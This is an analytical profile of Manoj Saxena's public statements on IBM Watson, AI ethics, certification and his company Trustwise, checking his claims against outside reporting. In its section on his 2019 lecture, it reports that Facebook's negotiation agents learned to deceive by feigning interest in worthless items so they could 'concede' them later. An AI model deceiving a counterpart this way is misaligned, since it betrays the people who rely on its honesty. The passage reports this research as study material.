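# Manoj Saxena's talks, interviews and op-eds on trustworthy AI

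## Who Saxena is, and what he said about Watson from 2011 to 2017

Manoj Saxena is a software entrepreneur and investor who ran the commercial side of IBM Watson, the question-answering system that won the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. He had founded and sold two software companies, Exterprise and Webify, when he joined IBM in 2006. In 2011 he became general manager of Watson Solutions, the group IBM set up to sell the system to businesses. Michal Lev-Ram (2014) reported in *IBM Watson chief departs to join Silicon Valley venture fund* that Saxena left in February 2014 for The Entrepreneurs' Fund, a Silicon Valley venture firm. His job there was to invest in "cognitive computing", IBM's name for systems that learn from data and interaction instead of following fixed rules. He later became executive chairman of CognitiveScale, an AI start-up with IBM among its investors.

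In 2016 Saxena founded the nonprofit now called the Responsible AI Institute, which assesses and certifies AI systems and practices. In 2022 he founded Trustwise, which sells software for checking and constraining AI systems. So for most of the time from 2011 to 2026, he was selling or investing in some version of what he recommended. This is a reason to look for outside evidence whenever he claims a result, though it doesn't make him wrong.

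Publicity for Saxena's appearances, such as the biography accompanying Brave's late-2025 podcast episode *AI That Acts*, often calls him the "father of IBM Watson". The label is promotional. The journalist Steve Lohr (2021) recounted in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that David Ferrucci, a scientist at IBM Research, pitched the idea in 2006 and assembled a team that grew to more than two dozen people. A speaker's biography from the University of Manchester lists Ferrucci as the project's principal investigator. Saxena took over after Watson's television win, and his job was to find customers.

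The Watson that Saxena had to sell filled a room. It had thousands of processors and held reference books, electronic books and Wikipedia entries. Ferrucci told IBM's business staff that his team had engineered it to pick out word patterns and predict the right answers in a trivia game. He warned them that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. Lohr's sources remembered the staff listening politely and doing little more.

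### Selling Watson, 2011 to 2014

Saxena's public description was grander. In October 2011 he told the technology site SiliconANGLE that he wanted to correct the idea that Watson was a question-and-answer technology. "Watson is a reasoning and learning system," he said (*IBM Watson Moves Beyond Jeopardy to the Doctor’s Office*, 2011). His group of about 100 people planned to sell Watson with what he called industry cartridges, packages of content and training tools for one line of business. The health insurer WellPoint was already piloting Watson as a doctor's assistant.

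He was more careful about timing. Around the start of his tenure, he said commercial acceptance could take ten years, according to Dan Burger's *Saxena Leaves IBM, Watson Not Talking* (2014). That forecast has held up better than most of what he said about Watson in the next three years.

IBM (2013) announced the first commercial Watson products on 8 February 2013, jointly with WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. One of them helped WellPoint's nurses with utilisation management, the process by which an insurer decides which treatments it will cover. Saxena told Forbes that 90% of the nurses in the field who used Watson for this work followed its guidance (*IBM's Watson Gets Its First Piece Of Business In Healthcare*, 2013). This figure is a rate of compliance, and it doesn't show whether patients did better. It also doesn't show whether nurses followed a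 recommendation because it was sound or because it matched the written guideline they would have applied anyway.

Saxena's claims had grown again by that autumn. In a keynote at an IBM conference, reported that November in *Watson's Prodigy Leads Power Systems Into The Cognitive Era* (Burger, 2013), he said Watson could read and understand the entire medical records of a large hospital in six seconds. The hardware had shrunk from almost 3,000 processor cores to a single server. He expected the 20 existing copies of Watson to become more than 100 within a year, each tuned to the language of one industry. He said Watson would in time "change the way medicine is researched, taught, practiced, and paid for". He called a conversation with blood cancer specialists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston one of the high points of his career.

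MD Anderson had also been one of Saxena's biggest problems. He said the project there had been "in a ditch" in early 2013, a remark the Wall Street Journal published in January 2014 and IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* relayed. Fierce Healthcare's *IBM's Watson slow to convert knowledge into dollars and cents* reported that doctors and IBM engineers had not understood each other's needs. The Journal also put Watson's total revenue at less than $100 million by late October 2013, against a target of $10 billion a year within a decade. The project may have recovered by the time of the keynote, but Saxena told his listeners about the specialists' hopes and, at least in Burger's account, did not mention the earlier trouble.

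### The TED talk and Homo digitalis

In a TED talk, *Bending the Knowledge Curve*, Saxena predicted that by 2020 Watson would change how medicine is researched, practised and taught. He closed the talk with a line about "Homo digitus", his name at the time for what humans are becoming as they merge their lives with digital technology.

Saxena returned to the idea under a slightly different name in *Five Questions For … Manoj Saxena, AI Investor & Ex-IBM Watson Chief*, an Xconomy interview from February 2017. It opens with his view that humanity is entering the age of "homo digitalis". He said machine learning and virtual reality would combine to turn the whole world into a touch screen, and AI would amplify the brain as industrial machines had amplified arms and legs. He hoped the amplified brain would help with climate change, scarce resources and unequal economic opportunity. By the 2025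 podcast, the phrase had become "the end of homo sapiens and the beginning of Homo Digitalis", with the iPhone as the starting point. Little in any of these versions could be contradicted by evidence, since they combine an image of augmentation with a bolder claim about the species.

*Bending the Knowledge Curve* probably dates from 2012 or 2013, when Saxena was at IBM, although on that podcast he said he gave a TED talk on this theme "about eight years ago", which would mean around 2017. The medical forecast in *Bending the Knowledge Curve* is nearly word for word the one in his 2013 keynote, and he had left IBM by early 2014. It would also have been odd in 2017 to promise that Watson would transform medicine within three years. Either he misremembered the date by several years or he was thinking of a second talk.

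### What became of Watson in medicine

The forecast for 2020 failed. MD Anderson is the best-documented case because it is a public institution and a public audit covered the spending. The Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to be a bedside tool that would read a patient's electronic records alongside the cancer literature and recommend treatment. Watson handled doctors' notes and patient histories poorly. Midway through the project, the hospital switched to a new records system, and Watson could not access the patient data. MD Anderson abandoned the project in 2016, after four years and $62 million. IBM received $39.2 million, and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers received $21.2 million for a business plan, according to Forbes figures cited in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*.

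At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the problem was instead that Watson could recommend the treatment in the written guidelines, but so could simpler software. "You don't need Watson to do that," Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist at the hospital, told MIT Technology Review. Doctors there wanted something closer to a colleague. At one point, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, but IBM had shelved it by July 2021.

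A third partnership, with the University of North Carolina, came closest to working. Watson scanned thousands of research papers, linked the gene mutations they mentioned to a patient's genetic profile, and sometimes identified treatments that the physicians might have missed. The task suited the system, but the tool didn't become a successful product, and IBM discontinued it at the end of 2020.

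IBM spent more than $4 billion buying companies with medical data, billing records and images for Watson Health, a division it created in 2015. In 2022 it sold the business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners for $1 billion, according to the copy of Wikipedia's *IBM Watson* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

IBM's managers have defended Watson throughout. Mike Rhodin, who took over Watson from Saxena, responded to the "in a ditch" report by telling the business site Xconomy that IBM was "quite comfortable where the business is" (*MD Anderson Leverages IBM Watson in Cancer-Fighting Efforts*). In 2021 the company described Watson to Lohr as a learning journey and pointed to 40,000 customers in 20 industries, more than double the number four years earlier. An outside test by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence found that Watson did as well as Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's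 services on standard language tasks, and sometimes better. Judging by the customer numbers, Saxena's ten-year estimate for commercial acceptance looks about right, although those customers were mostly buying help with customer service, accounting and other routine work.

Saxena appears to bear part of the responsibility for the medical failure. He left two years before MD Anderson gave up and a year before IBM created Watson Health, and it was Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, who called health care the company's "moon shot". But the early hospital partnerships ran while he was in charge, and the forecasts were his own. He more or less conceded the point in 2021, when he told Lohr that the original aim of doing pioneering work for society was laudable but unrealistic, and that the challenges were "far more difficult and time-consuming than anticipated".

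### The 2017 keynote: JARVIS, HAL and the black box

Some of that experience shows in a keynote that Saxena gave in New York in 2017 to an audience of the investment firm Insight Partners. According to Insight Partners' *The Future of AI is Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2017), his main argument was that the future belonged to AI that advises people and leaves the decision to them, which he proposed calling "augmented intelligence". He contrasted HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which makes decisions for people, with JARVIS, the assistant in the Iron Man films, which offers timely suggestions and lets its owner choose. He traced this view to his first months at IBM, when he had stopped colleagues from calling the system "Dr. Watson".

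This is clear enough as a recommendation, but his prediction was stronger than his argument supported. In Insight's paraphrase, he held that AI "will not and cannot" take over what people do, and the comparison between two film characters gives no reason why it couldn't.

He told the audience that "ninety-nine percent of AI is not enterprise-ready" and that hundreds of AI companies were "walking dead" that built things because they could. He did not explain how he arrived at the 99%, and as chairman of a company that sold AI to enterprises, he stood to benefit if people thought poorly of its competitors. His practical advice was better than the statistic. He said businesses should begin with an outcome they wanted, run small projects and look for results within 90 days. IBM and MD Anderson had done nearly the reverse, with a four-year project on one of the hardest problems in medicine.

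Saxena then objected that AI could not explain why it had made a particular recommendation, so many promising systems would never pass a legal review. He would build much of his later career on this objection. If a patient dies under a treatment plan that an AI system proposed, the system may learn from the death, but nobody can call it to testify about why it chose one option over another. He warned that if you can't explain your AI, it probably won't work. For medicine, he proposed that the system lay out every step and submit many of its intermediate conclusions to human review, with qualified professionals making the final judgment.

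This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2013, when he advertised that Watson gave a confidence level and supporting evidence with each answer. The two statements are compatible only if evidence and a confidence level do not amount to an explanation. That position is defensible, because a system can attach a relevant paper to an answer it reached some other way, but he had not drawn the distinction while he was selling Watson.

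Saxena also sorted AI into three stages: narrow systems that are good at one thing, general systems as capable as a person at everything, and superintelligence that beats the best people in practically every field. In 2017, he thought the world was at the start of the first stage and superintelligence was at least 25 years away. He found that reassuring because it gave society time to adapt.

### The Dallas asthma system

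His main example of augmented intelligence was a system he and others had built for the childhood asthma unit at a Dallas children's hospital. Nurses there had relied on monthly appointments and medical records. The new system added census data, traffic and public transport updates, school schedules, pollen counts and an automated Twitter feed of allergen alerts.

Saxena described a night when the feed carried a warning that ragweed would bloom heavily in a Dallas suburb within days. The system recognised ragweed under its dozen or so other clinical names and searched the patient list for children in the area. After checking their histories and recent treatments, it picked out those most likely to react and flagged the ones whose insurance would not cover an attack. The nurses then chose from the options it offered, which were to contact parents and send transport vouchers for a hospital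 visit, ask schools to keep certain children indoors, or phone preventive prescriptions through to local pharmacies. Only a few of the parents with vouchers came in, so the system became less likely to suggest vouchers next time.

Saxena acknowledged that a skilled nurse could have done each step in this example, but no hospital has nurses to spare for checking pollen alerts against patient files around the clock. The example matches the division of labour he recommended, with the software searching and the nurses deciding.

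Saxena told his audience that fewer children had asthma attacks because of the system. Insight's account gives no count of attacks and no comparison group, and a general web search found no published evaluation, though one could exist in the medical literature. The hospital group, Children's Health, told NBC DFW that emergency visits for asthma had fallen by nearly 50% in four years. NBC DFW's report featured a self-management app for families. More recently, Children's Health reported a 70% fall in emergency visits and admissions among participating patients over two years. Children's Hospital Association's *This Children’s Hospital Reduced Asthma ED Visits by 70%* (2026) attributes that fall to dedicated educators, telehealth and virtual home assessments, and does not mention Saxena's system.

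The hospital, then called Children's Medical Center, had at least one other data project connected to the clinic, a separate partnership with the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation to predict which children were heading for an asthma crisis. With these efforts running at once, even a clear fall in attacks would not show which one had caused it. The mechanism Saxena described is plausible, but the benefit he claimed for it remains unproven.

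### Grandmasters and the lessons of Watson

Saxena ended the 2017 keynote by saying that the average age of a chess grandmaster fell by 12 years in the decade after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because young players were using the machine as a coach. In the Dallas Fed's *Artificial Intelligence Will Dramatically Affect Businesses* (2018), he said the average age fell by "over 10 years" in 15 years. He named no source either time.

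Both versions are hard to believe. Grandmasters keep the title for life, so those who already hold it get ten years older over the decade. If their average age was 40 at the start and the newcomers averaged 20 at the end, then, leaving deaths aside, the newcomers would have to outnumber them by 2.75 to one for the overall average to drop by 12 years. The claim is easier to believe if he meant the age at which players earn the title, but he didn't say that. Either way, younger grandmasters would be weak evidence for JARVIS, because chess players train with computers but compete without them, whereas the nurse in Dallas had the machine's suggestions in front of her when she decided.

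In the 2018 interview, Saxena drew four lessons from Watson, none of them about trust or explanation. The chess story supported one, that people should think of "human and machine" instead of human versus machine. The others were that a new class of computing would transform society by amplifying the brain, that AI has to go deep into one industry to succeed, and that it learns from patterns, whereas older software followed if-then rules.

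When he was asked a similar question on the Brave podcast in 2025, Saxena put trust and explanation first. He said people will not adopt a technology unless they can trust its output or someone can explain its decisions, and that winning a quiz show is very different from telling a cancer patient why a machine chose a combination of medicines. He again recommended depth in one domain, and added new advice to treat AI as a lasting business capability rather than a project.

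Saxena had raised the concern before the 2025 list, in his witness-stand argument of 2017. By 2025 he had given it a different place in Watson's history, which the record supports only in part. Lohr's account of the hospital projects is mostly about messy data, an incompatible records system, and doctors and engineers who misunderstood each other. At Sloan Kettering, Kris complained that Watson's advice repeated what doctors already knew, and a fuller explanation of that advice would not have helped him much.

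## Economic promise and social harm in his appearances of 2018 and 2019

Between late 2018 and July 2019, Saxena argued both that AI would make economies much richer and that it could badly hurt the people living in them. He made both claims in an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, an e-mail exchange with Xconomy, an article for Barclays, a lecture at George Washington University and an interview with Business Insider. He was also teaching a course on AI ethics at the University of Texas. Throughout this time he chaired CognitiveScale, whose customers included health care and financial companies.

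### Growth, jobs and advice for Texas

Saxena made the economic case most bluntly in the Dallas Fed interview, where he also listed his lessons from Watson. Asked how AI would affect American business over the next five years, he said it was "embrace or be extinguished". He called data the new oil and AI the refinery, and predicted that AI would end up in every business application.

As evidence, he cited how fast new products spread. He said television took 75 years to reach 50 million users, and the mobile game Pokémon Go took 14 days. In *Realising the potential of AI*, Saxena (2019) made the same point for Barclays, but said the telephone took 75 years and Pokémon Go took 19 days. The comparison is poor with either set of figures. A free game spreads fast because people already own the phones, whereas a bank that wants AI in its lending has to change its records and retrain its staff.

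Later in the Dallas interview, Saxena himself explained why AI had not yet raised productivity. He said a free car in 1915 would have done little for commerce because hardly anyone knew how to drive or maintain one. The explanation is good, but it suggests slow adoption, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast of extinction within five years. He named no company or industry that would be gone by 2023, so the forecast is hard to assess.

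Saxena said that "AI will replace tasks, not jobs". A few answers later, he said that concierges, fashion models, baseball umpires, mechanical drafters, credit authorisers and brokerage clerks would be dislocated and "in many cases, replaced". As stated, these claims contradict each other. The charitable reading is that AI will take over some tasks in most jobs, but a few jobs consist almost entirely of tasks it can do. He also expected new work in designing and maintaining AI systems, just as the car industry had created work for safety inspectors and car washes.

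Baseball umpires are a useful test case. Michael Osborne, co-author of a widely cited study of automation, put the probability of automation for umpires and referees at 98%. Major League Baseball introduced an automated system for judging balls and strikes with the 2026 season, according to MLB's *ABS Dashboard*. But human umpires still call every pitch, as PBS explained, and each team starts the game with two chances to challenge a call. Because the system took over a task while umpires kept their jobs, this case supports Saxena's slogan more than his list.

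Evidence from the wider labour market gives the slogan less support. Using American payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, in occupations where AI tends to automate the work. A policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR notes similar findings on young people's hiring in the US and Britain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen caution that they have not shown AI to be the cause and that the gap shrinks once they account for education. If AI is the cause, "tasks, not jobs" has held up for experienced workers but much less well for people looking for their first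 job.

Saxena advised young people to learn several disciplines, combining technology with the humanities, and to treat a career as a jungle gym in which a sideways move can be progress. He also told them to build digital skills and develop abilities that are hard for machines to imitate, such as empathy and teamwork. He expected wages to rise as AI lowered costs and investment grew. He didn't explain why the savings would reach workers instead of owners, even though he warned in the same interview that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor.

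That warning was one of five recommendations to the political and business leaders of Texas:

1. Learn about AI themselves, then work with schools and universities to educate the next generation.
2. Regulate the ownership and use of data, treating it as a basic human right.
3. Make AI tools accessible across social classes and regions, so that the gap between the haves and the have-nots does not grow.
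4. Encourage universities and industry to work together.
5. Prevent people from turning AI into a weapon.

He called the last of these the most worrying. He began with social media, where automated systems already produced fake advertisements on the fly and aimed them at individuals. He said that applying the same technique to drones, bombs or lasers would raise social concerns comparable in scale to those raised by nuclear weapons. Texas could do a good deal about education and something about data, but military technology is largely a federal and international matter, and he did not say what he wanted the state's leaders to do about it.

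### Amazon's recruiting tool and "rogue AI"

Saxena's tone was darker in December, when Xconomy asked him in *More Than a Tool, A.I. Must Be Used With Society in Mind* (2018) what he would put into the "Contract for the Web" proposed by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor. Saxena said AI needed such a contract even more, and called his version a "Contract for the Age of Intelligent Machines". It would require AI systems to deliver good outcomes for business and society, extend human intelligence, and cultivate transparency, accountability and trust. He added that the world would fairly soon reach a point after which it would be "impossible to course-correct".

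Saxena's example of what he called rogue AI was a recruiting system at Amazon that had learned to mark women down. The facts come from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation published two months earlier. Four consecutive sentences of his answer follow the article almost word for word, without naming it.

Amazon's team had trained its models on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The system penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed those effects but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

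The case is strong evidence of bias. It is weaker evidence of AI going rogue, because the system reproduced the pattern in its training data. It is weaker still as evidence of a point of no return, because Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015 and disbanded the team by the start of 2017, though outsiders learned of this only because five people talked to a reporter.

Saxena described the shift most neatly in the Barclays article of 8 January 2019. When he and his colleagues built Watson, he wrote, he was thinking about all the great things they could do, but "Now I'm thinking about the dangers of rogue AI." He compared AI to nuclear power, which causes chaos if unregulated, and added that AI is harder to contain because it costs much less to start and involves many more players.

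He advised companies to take five steps: hire AI ethics officers, write a framework for the use of client data and AI, deploy software that can inspect and audit AI systems, set up a review board to enforce the rules, and provide a remedy when a system harms someone. Only the last step directly helps the person harmed, and it is easy to leave out of a corporate ethics programme. The advice to deploy auditing software was close to an advertisement, because a few paragraphs earlier he had written that CognitiveScale had built "the world's first AI software" to put people and business values first.

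In the same article, Saxena tells companies that failure is fine. He wrote that a project with a 10% chance of success is worth trying if success improves things a hundredfold. That reasoning holds when the company bears all the losses from failure. If the project is used to decide who gets a loan, applicants bear some of those losses without sharing in the hundredfold gain. His advice to start with small projects limits that harm but doesn't remove it.

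### Where the $15 trillion comes from

Saxena relied on an estimate of AI's economic value from the consultancy PwC, which had also been paid for work on MD Anderson's failed Watson project. PwC launched the estimate in June 2017 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China (Chainey, 2017, *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*). According to PwC's *Sizing the prize*, AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, in 2016 prices. Higher productivity would account for $6.6 trillion of this, and the rest would come from consumers buying more as products improved.

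The Barclays article correctly gives the figure as up to 14% of global GDP in 2030. *Seeking Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, 2019) reports that three months later, at George Washington University, Saxena said AI would generate $15 trillion "over the next 11 years". PwC's page makes the mistake easy, because one caption refers to the total impact "in the period to 2030", while the text beneath it describes a gain in a single year. The mistake made his claim smaller, since if the annual gain rose in a straight line from zero in 2019 to $15.7 trillion in 2030, the total over those 11 years would be about $94 trillion.

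GDP figures for 2030 won't be enough to check the forecast, because it compares the world with a hypothetical one without AI. PwC expected China's GDP to be 26% higher and North America's 14.5% higher, with the two regions taking almost 70% of the gain. Developing countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia would get less than 6%. These regional figures fit Saxena's warning in Dallas that the United States could lose its lead to China, as well as his fear about unequal access, but in the Barclays article he quoted only the total.

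PwC has since tied the economic gains from AI to trust, as Saxena does. Its *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025) puts the possible gain by 2035 at 15 percentage points, falling to 8% in a scenario with less trust and cooperation and to 1% in a pessimistic one. PwC sells advice on AI and built these scenarios itself, so they illustrate Saxena's argument but do little to confirm it.

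### The Texas course

In spring 2019 Saxena taught "Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Design" at the University of Texas at Austin. UT Austin's *Center for Integrated Design Course Featured in The Wall Street Journal* (2019) reproduces a passage about the course by the Journal's John Murawski. Saxena was preparing students for an economy in which managers train and supervise both human and digital workers. He also encouraged them to consider careers as AI ethicists and AI auditors. He said that AI would damage many brands and that they would "learn it the hard way".

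His career advice was good for ethicists for about three years. The job site ZipRecruiter counted more than 12,000 listings for AI ethics roles in 2021 and just over 11,000 in 2022, according to WorkLife (2023). By June 2023 the count for that year was 1,139. Doubling that to allow for the remaining months still leaves a fall of about four-fifths from 2022. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) describes a British specialist who found in October that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff". Neither report counts auditors, the other career he recommended. But companies had evidently not followed the first step in his Barclays list, which was to hire ethics officers.

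### The lecture: five pillars and three examples

At George Washington University in April, Saxena told business students that AI was too important to leave to technologists. He said a company without AI would soon be like one without electricity, but that letting machines make decisions meant "making deals with the devil". People hand over more data in this bargain, and then more authority to decide for them.

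The nonprofit AI Global, which later became the Responsible AI Institute, was building tools for responsible AI around five pillars:

- data ownership
- explainability
- bias and fairness
- robustness, which usually means that a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile
- compliance

The five pillars are practical because an assessor can check a single product against most of them, but they omit much of what worried Saxena. Wilson reports his fear that AI would "make the rich richer and the evil more evil", yet a lending system could satisfy all five pillars and still widen the gap between rich and poor. So could a fair, explainable and lawful trading system that only large banks can afford. The pillars also do not cover the recommendations on access and weapons that he had given Texas a few months earlier. These problems depend on who has AI and what they want it for, so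 inspecting the software cannot resolve them.

He gave three examples of poorly thought-out design. One was a soap dispenser that did not respond to dark-skinned hands because its makers had modelled the sensor on light skin. This is a fair example, although a dispenser can fail this way without AI. Another was hypothetical, a charity's worry that an intelligent Barbie doll might not reflect local values.

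The third was a Facebook chatbot that "started developing its own language". This happened, but the popular version of the story is wrong. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each agent had private values for the items, so it had to bargain. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a better score. When the researchers let both agents keep learning from each other, the wording drifted from English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explained that one bot's "i i can i i i everything else" meant it would take three items and leave the rest.

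Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so the private shorthand the bots developed was no use to them. By Facebook's own account, the team fixed this by stopping one of the two agents from learning and continuing to train the other on human language as well as on results. Headlines such as Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* wrongly suggested that the company had shut the system down because it was out of control.

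Saxena, at least in Wilson's report, repeated only the true part. Even so, the example does not show thoughtlessness, since the researchers spotted the drift, prevented it and published what they had done. It is better evidence for his explainability pillar, because rewarding a system only for results does nothing to keep it readable. Designers have to train for that separately. Kahn thinks the problem could return if future agents learn mainly by reinforcement while cooperating with one another.

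*Deal or No Deal?* contained a much better example for a lecture on trust. Without being programmed to do so, some agents pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something else. Lewis and colleagues wrote plainly that their agents had learned to deceive.

### When he changed his mind

Saxena told the same audience that until two years earlier he had believed that technology was good. He now expected progress to come through expensive mistakes that would almost pull society apart, and he wanted people to discuss this "before we have our own version of Hiroshima".

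That puts the change in about spring 2017, which roughly fits his public statements. In February 2017 he was telling Xconomy about amplified brains and homo digitalis. In his keynote that year he objected to unexplained AI largely because companies would not be able to use it, but by 2019 he was worried that they would use it everywhere.

Wilson's report does not explain the change. Social media is a reasonable guess, since in Dallas Saxena brought up fake advertisements, and he later cited the public backlash against Silicon Valley as a sign of discontent. He still saw promise in AI. The Barclays article discusses rogue systems but ends with the trillions PwC projected and his hope of helping business and government reach them.

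### The pragmatist and the invisible algorithms

In July he told Business Insider that he was an "AI pragmatist", between utopians such as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and alarmists such as Tesla's Elon Musk. Zuckerberg and Musk had quarrelled publicly over AI in 2017. Saxena said that AI was neither good nor bad in itself, and that the outcome would depend on how and where people applied and regulated it.

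His language was more alarmed than his middle position would suggest. In the same interview he compared AI to nuclear power in wartime and humanity to "children playing with bombs", and referred to a murderous doll from a horror film. He differed from Musk mostly over which danger to fear. The middle position also suited his business, because only people who want to use AI and also see danger in it would buy governance software.

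Saxena argued that people should worry about "these invisible algorithms" rather than the Terminator or Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the same films. He said software would soon help decide college admissions, loans, promotions, visas and medical treatment. It would spread as electricity had, from a few streetlights to everything, and most people would not notice it. If those systems were biased, or only the well-off knew how to use them, the divisions behind Brexit and America's own troubles would grow, perhaps into civil unrest.

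This is a sensible description of what regulators should have been looking at in 2019, and Amazon's tool shows why the invisibility matters, since a rejected applicant would not have known that a model had scored her. But the word "wrong" is a mistake, because the danger of loan algorithms doesn't make anything else safe. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post responding to a similar article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He wrote that nobody would treat the wildfires climate change is causing now as a reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100.

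Alexander also thinks the two dangers differ in kind. A biased or oppressive algorithm makes an old human wrong more efficient, while a superintelligent system would be a new sort of actor whose ethics people only partly control. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says the serious concern is a very capable system with goals that conflict with ours, which would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". On that description, the catastrophic risk is itself an invisible algorithm rather than a Terminator.

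In 2017 Saxena had thought superintelligence was decades away, but he did not argue in the Business Insider interview that such systems were too far off to matter. The Future of Life Institute answers that argument by saying that some of the safety problems may take decades to solve, so work on them should not wait. Saxena's own warnings also count against him. He had told Dallas that weaponised AI was his greatest worry and told Xconomy that a point of no return was near. He could be read as fearing people who use AI as a weapon and dismissing only the idea of machines acting for themselves, but "impossible to course-correct" is close to what the alarmists were saying.

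A better defence is that attention and money are limited. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argues that more urgent harms should come first while researchers face tight resources. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* provides some evidence about attention. It describes three experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about bias or lost jobs, which worried them more throughout. The experiments tested only readers, and legislators' time and research budgets may work differently.

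The two camps could also share some of the work. Alexander gives the example of research into how an algorithm reaches its parole decisions, which might later help reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals. This research fits Saxena's explainability pillar, but it could also help address the danger he told people not to worry about.

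## His case for certification and practical governance, 2021 to early 2025

In 2019 Saxena had warned of rogue AI and invisible algorithms. By 2021 he was proposing, as a remedy, that an independent body inspect AI systems and certify those that passed. That year his nonprofit AI Global took the name Responsible AI Institute and launched a trial version of its certificate at George Washington University, where he had lectured two years earlier. In the institute's *What's in a Name?*, he described his commitment to responsible AI as "equal parts hope and equal parts fear".

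The Responsible AI Institute's staff had already mapped more than 90 standards, policies and frameworks, according to its slides *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021). But companies had no agreed way to show that a product met any of them. The certificate was meant to give them one. It started from the OECD's five principles, which call for AI that is innovative and trustworthy and respects human rights. More than 200 specialists in policy, law, auditing and data science helped build it, according to the institute's *AI Global Launches Responsible AI Certification Beta, Announces Rebranding*. The companies that piloted it included American Express, Deloitte and CognitiveScale, which Saxena chaired in 2019.

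### Advice for mortgage bankers

In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Saxena admitted at the Mortgage Bankers Association's technology conference in San Jose that AI had moved faster than he expected. MBA NewsLink's *#MBATech23* reports that he sorted its uses into automated AI, which replaces tasks, augmented AI, which pairs people with machines, and autonomous AI, which replaces people. He still favoured augmented AI, but including autonomous AI was a concession, because he had ruled it out in 2017.

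His advice was now stricter. He said companies should stop employees from using ChatGPT freely with company data until the company understood the technology and had safety rules in place. Then they should bring a model into a "clean room" with no internet connection and try it on one well-defined task, in a 60-day project with a small budget. This approach protects customers' data and limits the damage from a mistake. It is less effective at revealing harm, because borrowers can take years to default on a bad mortgage, and a pattern of unfair refusals may not show up in two months of test cases.

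Saxena wanted AI regulated "the way we regulate nuclear power" and said people would need AI to control AI. Nuclear regulators can refuse to license a reactor and can shut down one that is already running. A nonprofit that companies choose to join can do neither, and NewsLink did not report him proposing a body that could. He also told the bankers that if they thought the 2020 election was disruptive, they should wait until 2024. A fake recording of President Biden's voice did reach voters in New Hampshire that year, but the election result was not disputed as it was in 2020.

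NewsLink introduced him as the chairman of AI Global and did not mention Trustwise, which he had founded the year before.

### The RAISE benchmarks

In December 2023 the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced three tests under the name RAISE, short for Responsible AI Safety and Effectiveness:

- The corporate policy benchmark measures how complete a company's AI policy is.
- The hallucinations benchmark assesses how likely a company's language model is to produce false or misleading output.
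- The vendor alignment benchmark checks whether a supplier's AI policies match those of its customer.

Shih and Shankar explain in *RAISE Corporate AI Policy Benchmark Methodology* that the policy benchmark compares a company's policy with the institute's model policy. The model policy follows the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency.

Two of the three tests compare documents, so a hospital and its software supplier could score well on both without learning whether the software gives sound medical advice. The hallucinations test comes closer to measuring what a system does, but it does not require the step-by-step explanation that Saxena demanded in 2017. A good policy is still worth having, because employees can see what they may do and an auditor can hold them to it.

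### Trustwise: safety, cost and carbon

Trustwise launched publicly in June 2024 with $4 million from investors led by Hitachi Ventures. Its product, Optimize:ai, connects to a company's AI application and checks the output for invented facts, leaked data and breaches of policy. It also helps the company choose models and data centres that cost less and emit less carbon.

Saxena promoted it that week on the SecurityANGLE podcast. "Responsible AI is profitable AI," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trustwise launches Optimize:ai to tackle gen AI security and performance/risk management* (2024). The host's account, theCUBE Research's *Trustwise’s Optimize:ai Launches, All Eyes on Gen AI Safety and Efficiency*, adds that he spoke of an "AI risk trifecta" of cost, risk and environment, which he had since relabelled cost, compliance and sustainability. Both accounts wrongly say he founded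 the institute while still at IBM Watson; he had left IBM two years before the institute began.

The new label is narrower than the old one, because a company can comply with every rule and still do harm. Saxena's use of "alignment" is narrow in the same way. He said alignment got too little attention, and defined it as matching AI output to a company's requirements and its industry's regulations, so a predatory lender's chatbot could count as well aligned. AI safety researchers usually use the word for whether a system's goals match what people want.

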